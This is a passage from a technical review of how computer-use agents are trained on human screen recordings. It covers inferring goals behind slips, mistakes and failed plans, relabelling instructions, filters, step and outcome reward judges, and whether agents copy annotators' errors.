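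This is good evidence that the inferred dynamics captured something about what the players were trying to do, but weaker evidence that they believed the game was slower. The paper raises the possibility that they knew its speed but could not react in time. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could have made landing easier whatever the players believed. The human study tested assistance rather than reward learning, which took place only in simulation.

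For office recordings, the method suits the clerk better than the office worker because it assumes that a misunderstanding is stable. The clerk's misunderstanding of "Archive" is stable, so a developer could ask him to delete ten messages and see which button he uses. The office worker misread one email on one afternoon, and test tasks recorded the following week would show that she knows what cost centres are for.

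### Goals behind plans that fail

A person can also have the right goal and accurate beliefs but fail because she didn't think far enough ahead. If someone fills in a long form, leaves the page to look up a code and loses everything she typed, the recording ends with an empty form. A learner that relies on results might infer that she never wanted to submit the form.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again. For each possible goal, the model works as follows:

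1. The person searches ahead for a limited number of possibilities, looking first at moves that seem to lead towards the goal. The limit is random, with moderate lengths more likely than very short or very long ones.
2. She carries out the partial plan that the search produced.
3. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, she searches again from where she is.

The learner simulates many such planners with different goals. Each time the person acts, the learner gives more weight to the planners whose actions match the person's. The person's likely goals are those of the planners that still have substantial weight.

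One test was a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each work once. In one recording, a player who wants the blue gem uses his only key on the first of two doors, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. The learner identified the blue gem as his goal as soon as he opened that door. On ten recordings, six of them with detours or failures, the learner's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average guesses of eight people, compared with 0.51 for Boltzmann-based IRL.

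The researchers also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a recording. The last column shows results for a version of IRL that received the recordings in advance, so it could focus its calculations on the situations that would arise.

| Task | Partial planner | IRL | IRL with recordings in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi route, 3 goals | 67% | 92% | 86% |
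| Maze with keys, 3 goals | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Network attack, 20 goals | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary IRL did no better than chance in the maze and the network attack, mainly because its planning calculation hadn't converged. The version with advance access ranked the goals slightly better than the partial planner in every task. So the clearest gains from modelling partial plans are that the inferences resemble human ones and need far less computation. They took about 0.9 seconds per step in the maze, against 154 for ordinary IRL, which matters because computation is one of the main obstacles to using IRL in software. On recordings of five real people, the method ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the spelling task.

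*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of error to this model. At each step the person may slip, carrying out a random action instead of the planned one. She may also swap her goal for a similar one and later swap back. In the spelling task, someone who wants to spell "pear" might stack the blocks as "paer" before noticing.

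Once "paer" was complete, participants were confident that the goal was "pear", and the new model also gave "pear" a high probability. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves. Across all the recordings, the new model's probabilities correlated with people's guesses at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the spelling task. In the spelling task, its advantage was clearest when the recording contained a mistaken goal. A simpler model did slightly better on some of the other errors, and the Boltzmann model performed well on planning errors that took only a move or two to correct.

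The participants were better at inferring goals than at explaining errors. When a recording contained an error, 81 per cent noticed one in the maze and 70 per cent in the spelling task, but they correctly identified only 20 per cent of the slips. Developers who hire people to review recordings may therefore get better answers about what a person wanted than about whether an error was a slip or a mistake.

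The goal-swapping model comes close to describing what happened with the email, but "paer" is an easier case. It isn't one of the five words the learner was considering, so it must be an error. Sales is a valid cost centre, so choosing it doesn't reveal a mistake. Similarly, if the list of goals had included both "pear" and "reap", and someone who wanted "pear" had built "reap", the blocks alone would not have shown that she had made a mistake.

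To see how much the email helps, suppose people confuse training with sales, in either direction, 10 per cent of the time. A learner that sees only the charge to sales, and starts with equal probabilities for the two requests, assigns a 90 per cent probability to the sender having wanted sales. If the learner has also read the email and assigned 99 per cent to training before seeing the charge, it still assigns 92 per cent to training afterwards. The small drop is reasonable, because she might know something that isn't in the email.

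### Changing the instruction to fit the recording

When a recording doesn't match its instruction, the easiest fix is to rewrite the instruction. If a developer relabels the worker's recording as "File the Lisbon trip and charge it to sales", every step the worker took to choose the cost centre becomes correct. An agent can learn from the recording how to find the list of cost centres and pick one, and it can use the same skill when a request says to charge a trip to training.

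*GUI-ReWalk* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of labelling on a large scale. Its program first explores software by choosing actions at random. A language model then proposes a goal to pursue based on the screen, and revises the goal if progress stalls. Afterwards, it writes an instruction for each step and a description of the whole task. Training on these recordings raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements on the screen, from 20.8 to 35.1.

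Relabelling loses little in that setting, because no person had a goal when the random clicks began. Relabelling a human recording loses two kinds of information. The worker's clicks paired with the original email are an example of a failure, which a judge model needs in order to recognise failures. Song and colleagues had to create such mismatches artificially. The original pair is also evidence of how often people confuse the two cost centres, and the goal-swapping model depends on that rate.

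Relabelling also distorts the record of what people ask for. If 1,000 people are asked to charge an expense to training and 100 of them charge it to sales, the relabelled data will contain 100 requests for sales that nobody made. A learner that uses those frequencies to predict what people usually want will predict sales too often.

The new instruction also has to name every choice that could be wrong. "File the Lisbon trip" fits the recording but leaves out the cost centre, so an agent trained on it learns to choose sales when nobody has asked for sales. Developers can avoid most of these problems by storing the original instruction next to the new one and marking the recording as a mismatch.

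### Naming a goal from a recording

To relabel human recordings automatically, a system has to work out a goal from screens and actions. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) measured how well people and models do this. They showed them recordings of annotators carrying out a written task and asked them to describe the task without seeing it. A description counted as a match only if fulfilling it would always fulfil the original task, and vice versa. People's descriptions matched 80 per cent of the time for websites and 76 per cent for Android phones. Descriptions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old, matched 44 to 59 per cent of the time.

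Newer models should do better, but some recordings don't show what the task was. In one example the task was to turn on Wi-Fi, which was already on. The person opened the settings and stopped, so onlookers reasonably concluded that the task was to show the Wi-Fi settings.

In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case, in which somebody had to delete all emails from one sender but there weren't any. Their system summarises each step, then infers the goal from the summaries. To score it, they break the true and inferred goals into separate facts and combine the share of inferred facts that are true with the share of true facts that the system found. On this scale from 0 to 1, a small model scored 0.75 on Mind2Web, a set of website recordings, and 0.63 on AndroidControl.

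Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to AndroidControl's labels, because its collectors didn't check that each recording matched its task. When experts wrote new descriptions for 100 recordings, the small model scored 0.70 against them, up from 0.60 against the original labels. This improvement is ambiguous for reward learning, because an expert who watches the office worker's recording will write "charge it to sales", and a system that infers the same thing will get full marks.

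These systems largely assume that people make no goal errors. Berkovitch and colleagues explicitly assume that each recording fulfilled the person's intent, and they count any description that the recording doesn't fulfil as wrong. A system that worked out that the worker should have charged training would therefore lose points. Cohen and colleagues remove details from the training labels when the step summaries don't support them. This made the system invent less, raising the share of correct facts from 0.76 to 0.81, but it also removes the discrepancy that would expose a goal error. The assumption is reasonable for systems that describe what people did, but their output then describes the pursued goal, and a developer shouldn't mistake that for the informed goal.

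*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence of what people were pursuing, because it comes from the users themselves. Ninety phone users let a manufacturer log their activity for two months and wrote a short statement of intention when they switched apps. The best trained model's inferred intentions had an average similarity of 0.50 to the users' statements, where 1 means that the two texts have the same numerical representation. Two differently worded descriptions of one goal can score below 1, so 0.50 does not mean 50 per cent accuracy. Yan and colleagues also generated recordings with an agent and discarded the 13 per cent for which a language model judged that the agent had missed its goal or that the evidence was insufficient. Discarding these recordings makes the examples cleaner but removes the cases a learner would need to study failed goals.

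Ordinary screen activity is harder to interpret, because people browse idly and switch between tasks. In *PIRA-Bench*, Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 sequences of screenshots and asked what the user would want to do next. On a measure that penalises both missed and invented intentions, the best model scored 56.6 out of 100. People scored 93.9 but took 15 to 20 times as long. The models' main problem was inventing intentions. With irrelevant screens removed, 92 per cent of the intentions GPT-5.2 proposed were correct, compared with 51 per cent when those screens were included. An answer counted as correct if at least two of three annotators had inferred it, so the human score measures agreement among onlookers and might be lower against what the users really wanted.

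A longer recording can include context that a short one omits. *MemU-Bench* (2026) contains 118 deliberately vague tasks that an agent can resolve only by using the user's earlier screen history, which sometimes exceeds 700 screenshots. If the office worker's history went back far enough to include the email, a learner could compare the request with the charge. It would still have to recognise that the email she read that morning should be used to judge the form she filled in that afternoon.

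### When to ask

Deciding when software should offer help is an old problem. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese et al., 2013) describes models that inferred software users' changing goals from their actions and queries. The project's prototypes became the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97, the animated paperclip that many users found intrusive.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) uses a rule from Horvitz's later work to decide when to interrupt. The system watches the screen, stores guesses about the user with a confidence for each, and generates suggestions. It interrupts when

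p · B − (1 − p) · C₁ > −p · C₂

Here p is the probability that the user will value the suggestion, B is the benefit if she does, C₁ is the penalty for a needless interruption and C₂ is the penalty for staying silent when she needed help. Rearranging the formula shows that the system should interrupt when p is above C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂). If correcting a wrong cost centre is worth 10 points, missing it carries a penalty of 10 and a needless question carries a penalty of 1, the threshold is about 5 per cent. If the penalty for the question is 5, the threshold is 20 per cent. A language model estimates these quantities. So many suggestions passed the test that the developers limited them to one per minute.

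The rule doesn't account for how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose the learner is 92 per cent sure that the trip belongs to training, and the worker's answers about cost centres are right 90 per cent of the time. If she answers "sales", the probability of training falls only to 56 per cent, so the learner would choose training whatever she said, and asking wastes her time. If she answers from the same misreading that caused the error, her answer is even less informative.

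The wording of the question can affect which goal she reports. If asked "Which cost centre did you mean?", she will truthfully answer sales, which is her pursued goal. Asking "The email asks for training, but you charged sales. Which is right?" tells her the fact she may have missed, so she can answer with her informed goal. She can also explain if the sender phoned to change the cost centre.

Asking is therefore most useful when the possible goals require different results, the recording can't distinguish them, and the person knows the answer or will know it after seeing the evidence. The wrong cost centre case meets all three conditions if the learner has the email. If the learner has only her clicks and her description of the task, it has no reason to ask her, and the person to ask is whoever sent the request. A misclick she has already undone rarely justifies a question.

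There is good evidence from hospitals that making people check can prevent errors. Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial of two ways to prevent wrong-patient orders. An alert that asked clinicians to confirm the patient's identity with a click reduced the odds of a suspected wrong-patient order by 16 per cent. Requiring them to type in the patient's initials, sex and age reduced the odds by 40 per cent. The more demanding check worked better, probably because people can click "confirm" without looking.

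That trial tested checks before an action, and mostly concerned clinicians who had the wrong record open, so it doesn't show how well people answer questions about a recording they have already finished. The studies of intent extraction can't show this either, because they score a system's guess without letting it ask questions. Developers who commission recordings could test this cheaply by giving annotators written tasks and picking out the recordings whose results don't match the task. They could then ask half of those annotators the question alone and show the rest the evidence as well.

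## How do current training systems find human errors, and what do they do with them?

In the open training systems of 2025 and 2026, developers use other AI models to look for faulty steps in recordings, or train judge models to score an agent's steps. They don't ask demonstrators what they meant. A misclick usually leads to a visibly wrong screen, so a model has a good chance of detecting it. A habit that the checking model shares is much harder to find, and so is a wrong goal if nobody wrote down the right one.

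### Comparing the screens before and after a step

When Wang and colleagues trained models directly on recorded screens and actions, the models completed only 4.4 per cent of tasks in OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks that agents carry out on a working Ubuntu desktop. Adding written reasoning to each step helped a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced this reasoning in three roles:

1. A reflector compares the screenshots from before and after each action, and checks the action's code and the reasoning written for it. If it judges the step wrong or redundant, it writes down why, and the agent doesn't train on that step. If the step is correct, it describes what changed on the screen.
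2. A generator writes the reasoning that leads to the action. It uses the goal, the screenshots, the earlier actions and the reflector's earlier comments. For mouse actions, it also sees a red marker at the click position and an enlarged image of the area around it.
3. A summarizer rewrites vague goals as more precise ones, and scores the whole recording for alignment, efficiency and difficulty.

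After the office worker's misclick, the second screenshot shows an open note. The reflector should mark the click as wrong so that the agent doesn't learn to imitate it. The agent can still learn the correction, because the reasoning for her next step can explain that the click opened a note by mistake and that Ctrl+Z will close it.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model and about 17,000 recordings, this kind of reasoning raised OSWorld success from 11.5 to 15.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues conjecture that better self-correction explains the gain. However, the test doesn't isolate error handling, because it compared the new reasoning with a shorter style from an earlier system, and the new style also added planning, memory and descriptions of how the screen had changed. A cleaner test would keep the long reasoning and remove only the comments about mistakes. Another change in the same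 paper, unrelated to finding errors, produced a larger gain: mixing three levels of detail in the reasoning instead of using one raised the score from 13.1 to 18.5 per cent.

The reflector's value also depends on how often it is right. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* reports how well several other models, given the reflector's prompt, judged agents' steps that people had labelled good or bad. GPT-5 recognised 92.3 per cent of the good steps but only 61.6 per cent of the bad ones. Qwen3.6-27B recognised 95.1 per cent of the good steps and 36.6 per cent of the bad ones.

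If 5 per cent of the steps in human recordings are wrong, and a reflector performs on them as GPT-5 did on the agents' steps, it would remove about 10 per cent of all steps, and about 70 per cent of those would be correct. The error rate among the remaining steps would fall from 5 to about 2 per cent. These figures are a rough guide, because the benchmark uses selected steps by agents and the results don't include Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Losing many good steps at random would do little harm to a dataset as large as AgentNet, but the loss matters more if the reflector keeps rejecting the same good action because it is unusual.

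### Dropping steps that a model wouldn't repeat

Yang and colleagues started with about 170,000 steps from public phone and web recordings and kept 81,000 for supervised training. A model first wrote reasoning for each step and described the item to be clicked. It was given the recorded action but could choose a different one if there was a good reason. Two filters then removed suspicious steps.

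The first filter runs Qwen3-VL-8B ten times on each step and drops the step if fewer than three attempts match the recorded action. The second uses Qwen3-VL-32B to draw a box on the screenshot around the target, based on the target's description, and drops the step if the recorded click falls outside the box.

The position filter would probably miss the office worker's misclick. The model that describes the target is given her click on "Add note", so it will usually describe the target as the "Add note" item, and her click lands inside that item. The filter catches her error only if the model describes the target as "Add expense" despite the recorded click. The filter is better suited to catching faults in the logging, where the recorded coordinates don't fit a sensible description.

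The agreement filter is much better at removing misclicks, but it also removes rare correct actions. The table shows the filter's effect on the invented totals screen from earlier, assuming that the checking model chooses each action as often as people do.

| Action | Share before | Chance of passing | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to a spreadsheet | 60% | 99% | 70% |
| Use the built-in report | 35% | 74% | 30% |
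| Misclick | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The filter removes nearly all the misclicks, but it makes the common habit more frequent. It would remove a good shortcut that the model chose 5 per cent of the time just as completely, because it measures how familiar an action is to the checking model, which is only partly related to whether the action is right. It can therefore discard the steps a model could have learned most from, because the person knew something the model did not.

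The filter does not remove a habit that the checking model has also learned. If Qwen3-VL-8B has learned from other recordings that people export totals to spreadsheets, it will reproduce the office worker's detour. If it has learned to use the report instead, it will reject her detour even when her manager needs the file.

Filtering the supervised data for a 3-billion-parameter model raised its match with recorded actions on AndroidControl by 4.5 percentage points in one try and 6.3 points in four. The larger gain over four tries suggests that filtering didn't leave the agent with too few alternatives. But the test has only one recorded answer per step, so it doesn't show whether the agent lost good actions that its demonstrators rarely used.

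### Scoring every step

A process reward model can judge actions that no person recorded. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained the one in *GUI-Shepherd* on 52,000 steps. Agents performed the steps, and people only labelled them. Half the steps came from agents attempting whole tasks on emulated phones. The other half came from single attempts on screens from AndroidControl, which added a wider range of apps.

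Annotators labeled each step according to whether the action helped or hindered the instruction, or as "unsure", and the developers discarded the unsure steps. GPT-4o then wrote explanations for the remaining labels, and the reward model learned to write an explanation before labeling a step.

Human labels were more accurate than GPT-4o's. Experts checked 100 labels from each source and agreed with 98 per cent of the human labels and 86 or 92 per cent of GPT-4o's, depending on its prompt. Chen and colleagues then trained a judge on each set of labels and used it to choose the best of several actions an agent proposed at each step. On AndroidWorld, the agent completed 32.8 per cent of tasks without a judge, 33.6 and 34.4 per cent with the two judges trained on GPT-4o's labels, and 36.2 per cent with the judge trained on human labels. These results are in the expected order, but the highest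 and lowest differ by only four of the 116 tasks.

Using the judge's scores as rewards during reinforcement learning had a larger effect, raising success from 32.8 to 40.5 per cent. Rewarding only the outcome raised it to 37.0 per cent. An outcome reward credits every step of a successful run equally, including a misclick that the agent later undid, while a step judge can give that misclick no credit.

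The lead over outcome rewards is four tasks, so the experiment needs repeating. The process reward model also supplied the starting weights for the value model, a second network that estimates future reward during training. Unless the outcome-only run started from the same weights, the two runs differed in more than the reward.

A result on AndroidControl suggests that when a trained judge selects an agent's actions, much of the benefit comes from having several candidates to choose from. The agent picked the right type of action on 77.4 per cent of steps when it answered once, 80.8 per cent when it chose among three candidates using its own probabilities, and 81.1 per cent when the judge, GUI-Shepherd, chose. Self-checking thus helped nearly as much as the trained judge in this test, although Chen and colleagues call the gain from self-checking minor.

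The judge receives only the instruction, the current screenshot and the action, not what the agent did earlier or what happened next. It therefore has little basis for deciding whether an export is a sensible way to get a table or a waste of time.

### Judging a step by what came later

Two systems from 2026 score a task's steps only after the task is over. The October paper on adaptive groups divides a finished task into stretches of actions that share a subgoal, such as opening the claim or choosing the cost centre. A model then gives each action one label for whether it worked and another for its contribution to the subgoal, which can be "milestone", "useful-efficient", "useful-inefficient", "exploratory", "redundant" or "harmful". The model can use later actions in the same stretch to choose these labels.

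A fixed table turns each pair of labels into a score between 0 and 1. The model also scores each stretch for its contribution to the whole task, and revises that score after seeing all the others. The reward for an action is

r = r_action × (0.1 + 0.9 × r_group)

where r_action is the score for the action and r_group is the revised score for its stretch.

This formula fits the distinction between slips and mistakes. A misclick should get an action score of 0, so its reward is 0 however well the rest of the stretch went. The office worker's click on "Sales" did what she intended, so it might get an action score of 1. But if the instruction names training, the stretch where she chose the cost centre should get a score of 0, which reduces the reward for her click to 0.1. The label "useful-inefficient" would also fit her export if she needed only the totals.

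The judgements improved when the model saw more of the task. With Qwen3.6-27B, the method classified 81.2 per cent of the labelled steps correctly, compared with 67.3 per cent for OpenCUA's reflector prompt with the same model. It recognised 73.2 per cent of the bad steps, twice the reflector's share. Replacing the flexible stretches with fixed windows of five screenshots reduced overall accuracy to 73.4 per cent.

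Errors remain hard to find when most steps are good. On CUAStepBench, a benchmark in which people labelled every step, the method found 57.0 per cent of the errors. Only 30.9 per cent of the steps it flagged were errors, so deleting every flagged step would remove more than two good steps for each bad one.

The method is also hard to apply to human recordings because it finds subgoals by reading the text that an agent writes alongside each action, and people don't write such text as they click. A developer could generate reasoning for each action, as OpenCUA does, but that reasoning would be a guess about what the person was trying to do. If it presents a misclick as deliberate, the judge may accept that explanation.

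*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tracks the objects in the task instead of the agent's stated subgoals. For the expense claim, these might include "Lisbon" and "training". While an object is visible, its score is the model's confidence that it has recognised the object. After the object disappears, its score halves at each step, or falls by a fifth if the object is persistent, such as the open application.

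A high or changing score marks a step as possible progress. A model then collects related screenshots from anywhere in the task and decides whether the step achieved something new. The final reward weights the average object score at 40 per cent and the model's decision at 60 per cent. Because the method doesn't require a fixed sequence of milestones, a person or agent can get credit for reaching the totals through either the spreadsheet or the report.

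However, an object can be visible when no progress is being made. If the office worker opens a note by misclicking while "Lisbon" and "training" stay on the screen, that step can still earn a reward of 0.4. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, steps in failed tasks received an average reward of 0.39, compared with 0.81 in successful ones. Some of the credit for failed tasks is deserved, since an agent can make real progress before it fails.

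The method raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's success on AndroidWorld from 48.3 to 62.3 per cent. Training with outcome rewards alone gave 54.3 per cent, and the best competing step reward, which uses milestones, gave 60.3. The adaptive-group paper tested its own version of the method as a judge of single steps, and it classified only 62.1 per cent of the labelled steps correctly. Because a competing group built that version and used a different checking model from some of the original experiments, the result doesn't settle how well the method judges steps.

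Adaptive groups also improved training, though the evidence is less clear. Across three OSWorld applications, the average success rate over three evaluations was 34.5 per cent with adaptive groups, 30.4 per cent with outcome rewards and 22.6 per cent before training. The 4.1-point lead over outcome rewards is smaller than the standard deviation between evaluations, which was over 5 points for both methods. The agent had also trained on 75 of the 140 test tasks.

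### When the demonstration itself failed

Outcome judges, by contrast, do not assess the value of individual steps. Song and colleagues trained one such judge, ExeVRM, which receives the instruction and a video made of screenshots, one taken after each action. It does not receive the actions or any reasoning, so it can judge people and agents in the same way.

Its training data contain about 53,000 recordings. Some 23,000 are attempts by 30 different agents at OSWorld tasks, where a program checked the final state and found that 32 per cent had succeeded. The developers counted the AgentNet recordings as successes without such a check. To turn recordings into failures, GPT-5.2 wrote instructions that didn't match them, explained each mismatch and identified the step where it became clear. The researchers checked these pairs by hand and kept the good ones.

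The office worker's recording, paired with the original request to charge the trip to training, goes into the data as a success. This wrongly teaches the judge that charging sales satisfies a request to charge training. GPT-5.2 might also propose "charge the trip to training" as a plausible wrong instruction for the same recording. The data would then contain the recording with nearly the same request, labeled once as a success and once as a failure.

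As with the match reward, scattered failures should do little harm, but if most annotators shared a misreading, the judge would learn to reward agents for the wrong result. Pairing recordings with deliberately mismatched instructions offers some protection. For example, a recording in which an item is correctly charged to the training cost centre might be paired with a request to charge it to sales, which would teach the judge that the cost centre matters.

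Failed demonstrations can also distort the test. Song and colleagues tested the judge on recordings held out from the same collection. If 5 per cent of the supposed successes were failures, and successes made up half the test, a perfect judge would score only 97.5 per cent, and a judge that had learned the annotators' errors could score higher.

The judge was 84.7 per cent accurate overall, but it was less accurate where the failures were real than where they were constructed. In the three groups where the failures came from mismatched instructions, it scored between 83.5 and 89.0 per cent and beat every general model tested. On the agents' OSWorld attempts, where the failures were real, it scored 82.5 per cent, below Seed-2.0 Pro (85.1) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.6), neither of which was trained on these data. The gap is only a few recordings, but it suggests that learning to recognise a mismatched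 instruction is easier than learning to recognise an attempt that went wrong.

Developers could use a judge to check demonstrations for failures before counting them as successes. They should train the judge on outcomes that a program or a person has verified, because a judge trained to accept every demonstration will have trouble rejecting any.

### The three errors under each method

None of these papers tests its method on human recordings with known errors. The table shows what each design implies for the office worker, assuming she needed the totals but not the spreadsheet.

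| Method | Misclick she undid | Spreadsheet export | Wrong cost centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA's reflector | Likely to catch it | Unlikely, since each step changes something useful | Possible if the goal names training |
| GUI-Libra's agreement filter | Likely to drop it | Only if the model prefers the report | Only if the goal names training and the model disagrees |
| GUI-Libra's position filter | Unlikely | No | No |
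| GUI-Shepherd | Likely | Unlikely | Possible if the goal names training |
| Adaptive groups | Likely | Yes, as useful but inefficient | Possible if the goal names training |
| StainFlow | Partly, since visible objects still earn credit | No, both routes earn credit | Possible if the goal names training |
| ExeVRM | No, the result is unaffected | No, if both routes give the same result | Possible, unless it has learned to accept the error |

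A system is sometimes right not to flag an error. For example, ExeVRM should not reject a claim just because the worker opened and closed a note along the way.

A method that penalises the export could also be wrong, because the judge, like any other observer, has to infer what the manager needs. The adaptive-group method can at least lower the score of a detour without treating it as a failure.

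The last column depends on the written goal, and OpenCUA's summarizer could remove evidence of an error when it rewrites that goal. Wang and colleagues describe the rewritten goals as more precise and better aligned. If the summarizer aligns the goal with the recording, it may replace "training" with "sales". A low alignment score could reveal the mismatch, but only if it is based on the original wording. If the worker originally wrote "sales", none of these methods has any sign of an error.

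### Deleting errors, reducing their weight or keeping them as lessons

Deleting a bad step keeps the agent from copying it and requires only a yes-or-no label from the checking model. But developers also have to decide what to do with the steps around it. If they delete a misclick from the history but keep the undo that followed, the agent trains on a Ctrl+Z with no apparent reason. If they delete both, the agent gets no practice at recovering from a wrong click.

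When it is uncertain whether a step is an error, reducing the step's weight loses less information than deleting it. In the earlier example of the "Save" and "Delete" buttons, a click followed by an undo had a 96 per cent probability of being a slip. A developer using behaviour cloning could give that click 4 per cent of its normal weight. An unfamiliar shortcut that the checker rated 60 per cent likely to be wrong would keep 40 per cent of its weight, whereas a filter would delete it. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, because a checker that consistently overestimates the probability that shortcuts are wrong would still make the agent learn too little from them.

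Yang and colleagues' scaling method weakens the penalty for not matching a recorded step but still gives the full reward for copying a recorded error, so it doesn't weight steps by quality. Graded step rewards come closer to doing so, but the systems described here apply them to agents' attempts, not to human steps.

OpenCUA uses the third option, which excludes the bad step as a training target but trains the agent on the correction. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether human errors are the right material for teaching agents to correct mistakes. They compared agents' failures on OSWorld with the errors in several training sets, including AgentNet. The errors in the training data were mostly in carrying out single actions and were visible at once. Agents more often misjudged their progress or chose a bad plan, and several steps could pass before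 the error became apparent.

Bu and colleagues measured recovery by putting agents into tasks that had already gone wrong. The 1,216 test cases cover 11 kinds of error, and the agent takes over immediately after the error or one, three or five steps later. A language model also judges whether the agent recognises the problem when it takes over.

| Agent | Recognised the error | Finished when taking over at once | Finished when taking over five steps later |
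|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 39.6% | 23.3% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3% | 40.7% | 19.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 25.9% |

OpenCUA-7B recognised more errors than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent of similar size, but recovered less often when the error was five steps old. This fits the idea that brief human slips teach an agent to notice errors but not how to recover from a long detour. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of this difference comes from the human errors.

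Bu and colleagues' training method turns agents' errors into examples of recovery. It runs an agent several times on the same task and arranges the attempts as a tree. In successful attempts, it finds screens where the agent often proposes a wrong next step, and restarts from them to find new failures. In failed attempts, it locates the error, draws advice from nearby attempts and tries to finish the task from the bad state. As in OpenCUA, the wrong steps remain in the history, but the agent trains only on steps judged correct.

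The 7-billion-parameter model finished 43.5 per cent of tasks when it took over immediately and 26.7 per cent when it took over after five steps, better than either of the other 7-billion-parameter agents in the table. The method used 20,000 tasks and produced 800,000 training samples, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of data.

Human slips are worth keeping in the training data because agents also click the wrong item, and a recording of someone closing an unwanted note in one second shows them how to recover. But people rarely record themselves discovering that their plan has been wrong for the last five minutes and working their way back, so agents need another source of practice for that. If the worker never noticed a goal error, the recording contains no recovery to learn from.

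### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table gives success rates in per cent before and after each kind of training. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld.

| Test | System | Year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | UI-TARS-1.5-7B trained with GUI-Shepherd | 2025 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| AndroidWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B trained with GUI-Libra | 2026 | 30.4 | 42.6 |
| AndroidWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B trained with StainFlow | 2026 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
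| OSWorld-Verified | OpenCUA-32B | 2025 | 3.9 | 34.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified | OpenCUA-72B | 2025 | 5.0 | 45.0 |
| OSWorld | Bu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model | 2026 | not given | 47.4 |

These open research models are not the best agents available in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 61.4 per cent on OSWorld-Verified in Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. GUI-Libra and StainFlow both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, but before their own training the model scored 30.4 per cent in one paper and 48.3 in the other. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 32.8 per cent in Chen and colleagues' tests and 16.5 in Yang and colleagues'. Differences in the test set-up, such as the step limit and whether the agent gets a running summary of its work, can matter as much as the training method. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding such summaries alone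 raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 30.4 to 39.1 per cent.

The comparisons with outcome rewards are more informative because each used a single set-up. Step rewards added 3.5 points with GUI-Shepherd, about 8 with StainFlow and about 4 with adaptive groups. These gains are all in completed tasks, so an agent that exports every table to a spreadsheet gets full marks if it finishes within the step limit.

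## Do trained agents learn what people meant or copy what they did?

To test whether an agent learned what people meant or copied what they did, researchers can show people the agent's action and the recorded human action for the same screen, and ask whether each is right. Task-completion scores can't distinguish the two. Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *AMEX*. Their agent is long out of date, but it made fewer errors than the annotators whose recordings it had learned from. Other evidence suggests that agents are much worse at dropping an error or a habit that many demonstrators share.

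### When judges compared an agent with its annotators

The test used Android in the Wild, a 2023 collection of phone recordings with about 510,000 screenshots. The 7-billion-parameter agent had trained on this collection and on AMEX, a newer one that Chai and colleagues built. It matched the recorded action on 78.72 per cent of the steps in Android in the Wild's test set.

Judges reviewed two random samples of recorded tasks. One came from tasks where the agent had matched the recording unusually rarely, on about 66 per cent of steps, and the other came from the remaining tasks. The judges removed repeated screenshots, then marked each action as right or wrong. They could accept both the agent's action and the recorded one for the same screen.

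| Sample | Agent's actions accepted | Recorded actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with low agreement | 86.43% | 81.25% |
| Remaining tasks | 93.95% | 93.43% |

The percentages for individual task categories imply about 630 screens in the low-agreement sample and 700 in the sample of remaining tasks. On the low-agreement tasks, the agent led in all five categories, and its overall lead is probably too large to be due to chance. On the remaining tasks, it led by about six screens.

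An agent that copied every recorded action would have had the same error rate as the annotators. This one did better, as we would expect if most errors were scattered and the agent learned the most common action instead. Android in the Wild suits this kind of learning because it contains many recordings of each instruction. This repetition, which Chai and colleagues criticise as redundant, gives a model several correct examples alongside one slip.

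The result also shows that a match score can badly underestimate an agent. On the low-agreement tasks, the agent matched about 66 per cent of the recorded actions, but judges accepted 86 per cent of its actions, so at least 20 of every 34 mismatches were valid. This is approximate because the judges had removed some screenshots, but it gives a lower limit of roughly 20 per cent for η, the probability that an action is valid but differs from the recorded one.

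However, outvoting may not explain the agent's lead. The agent was also trained on AMEX, which includes about 300,000 human-checked descriptions of what screen elements do. Adding AMEX raised its match score from 76.28 to 78.72 per cent. The judges didn't assess the agent trained on Android in the Wild alone. If that agent had also beaten the recordings, the case for outvoting would be much stronger.

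The test also can't detect habits. A judge who sees someone exporting expenses to a spreadsheet will probably accept each step, since it moves the task forward.

### Annotators who search and annotators who browse

Chai and colleagues noticed that annotators for Android in the Wild tended to open an app by searching for its name, while AMEX's annotators tended to look through the phone's app library. Agents trained on one collection did badly on the other. The table shows the percentage of recorded actions these agents matched.

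| Trained on | Tested on Android in the Wild | Tested on AMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | 76.28 | 45.6 |
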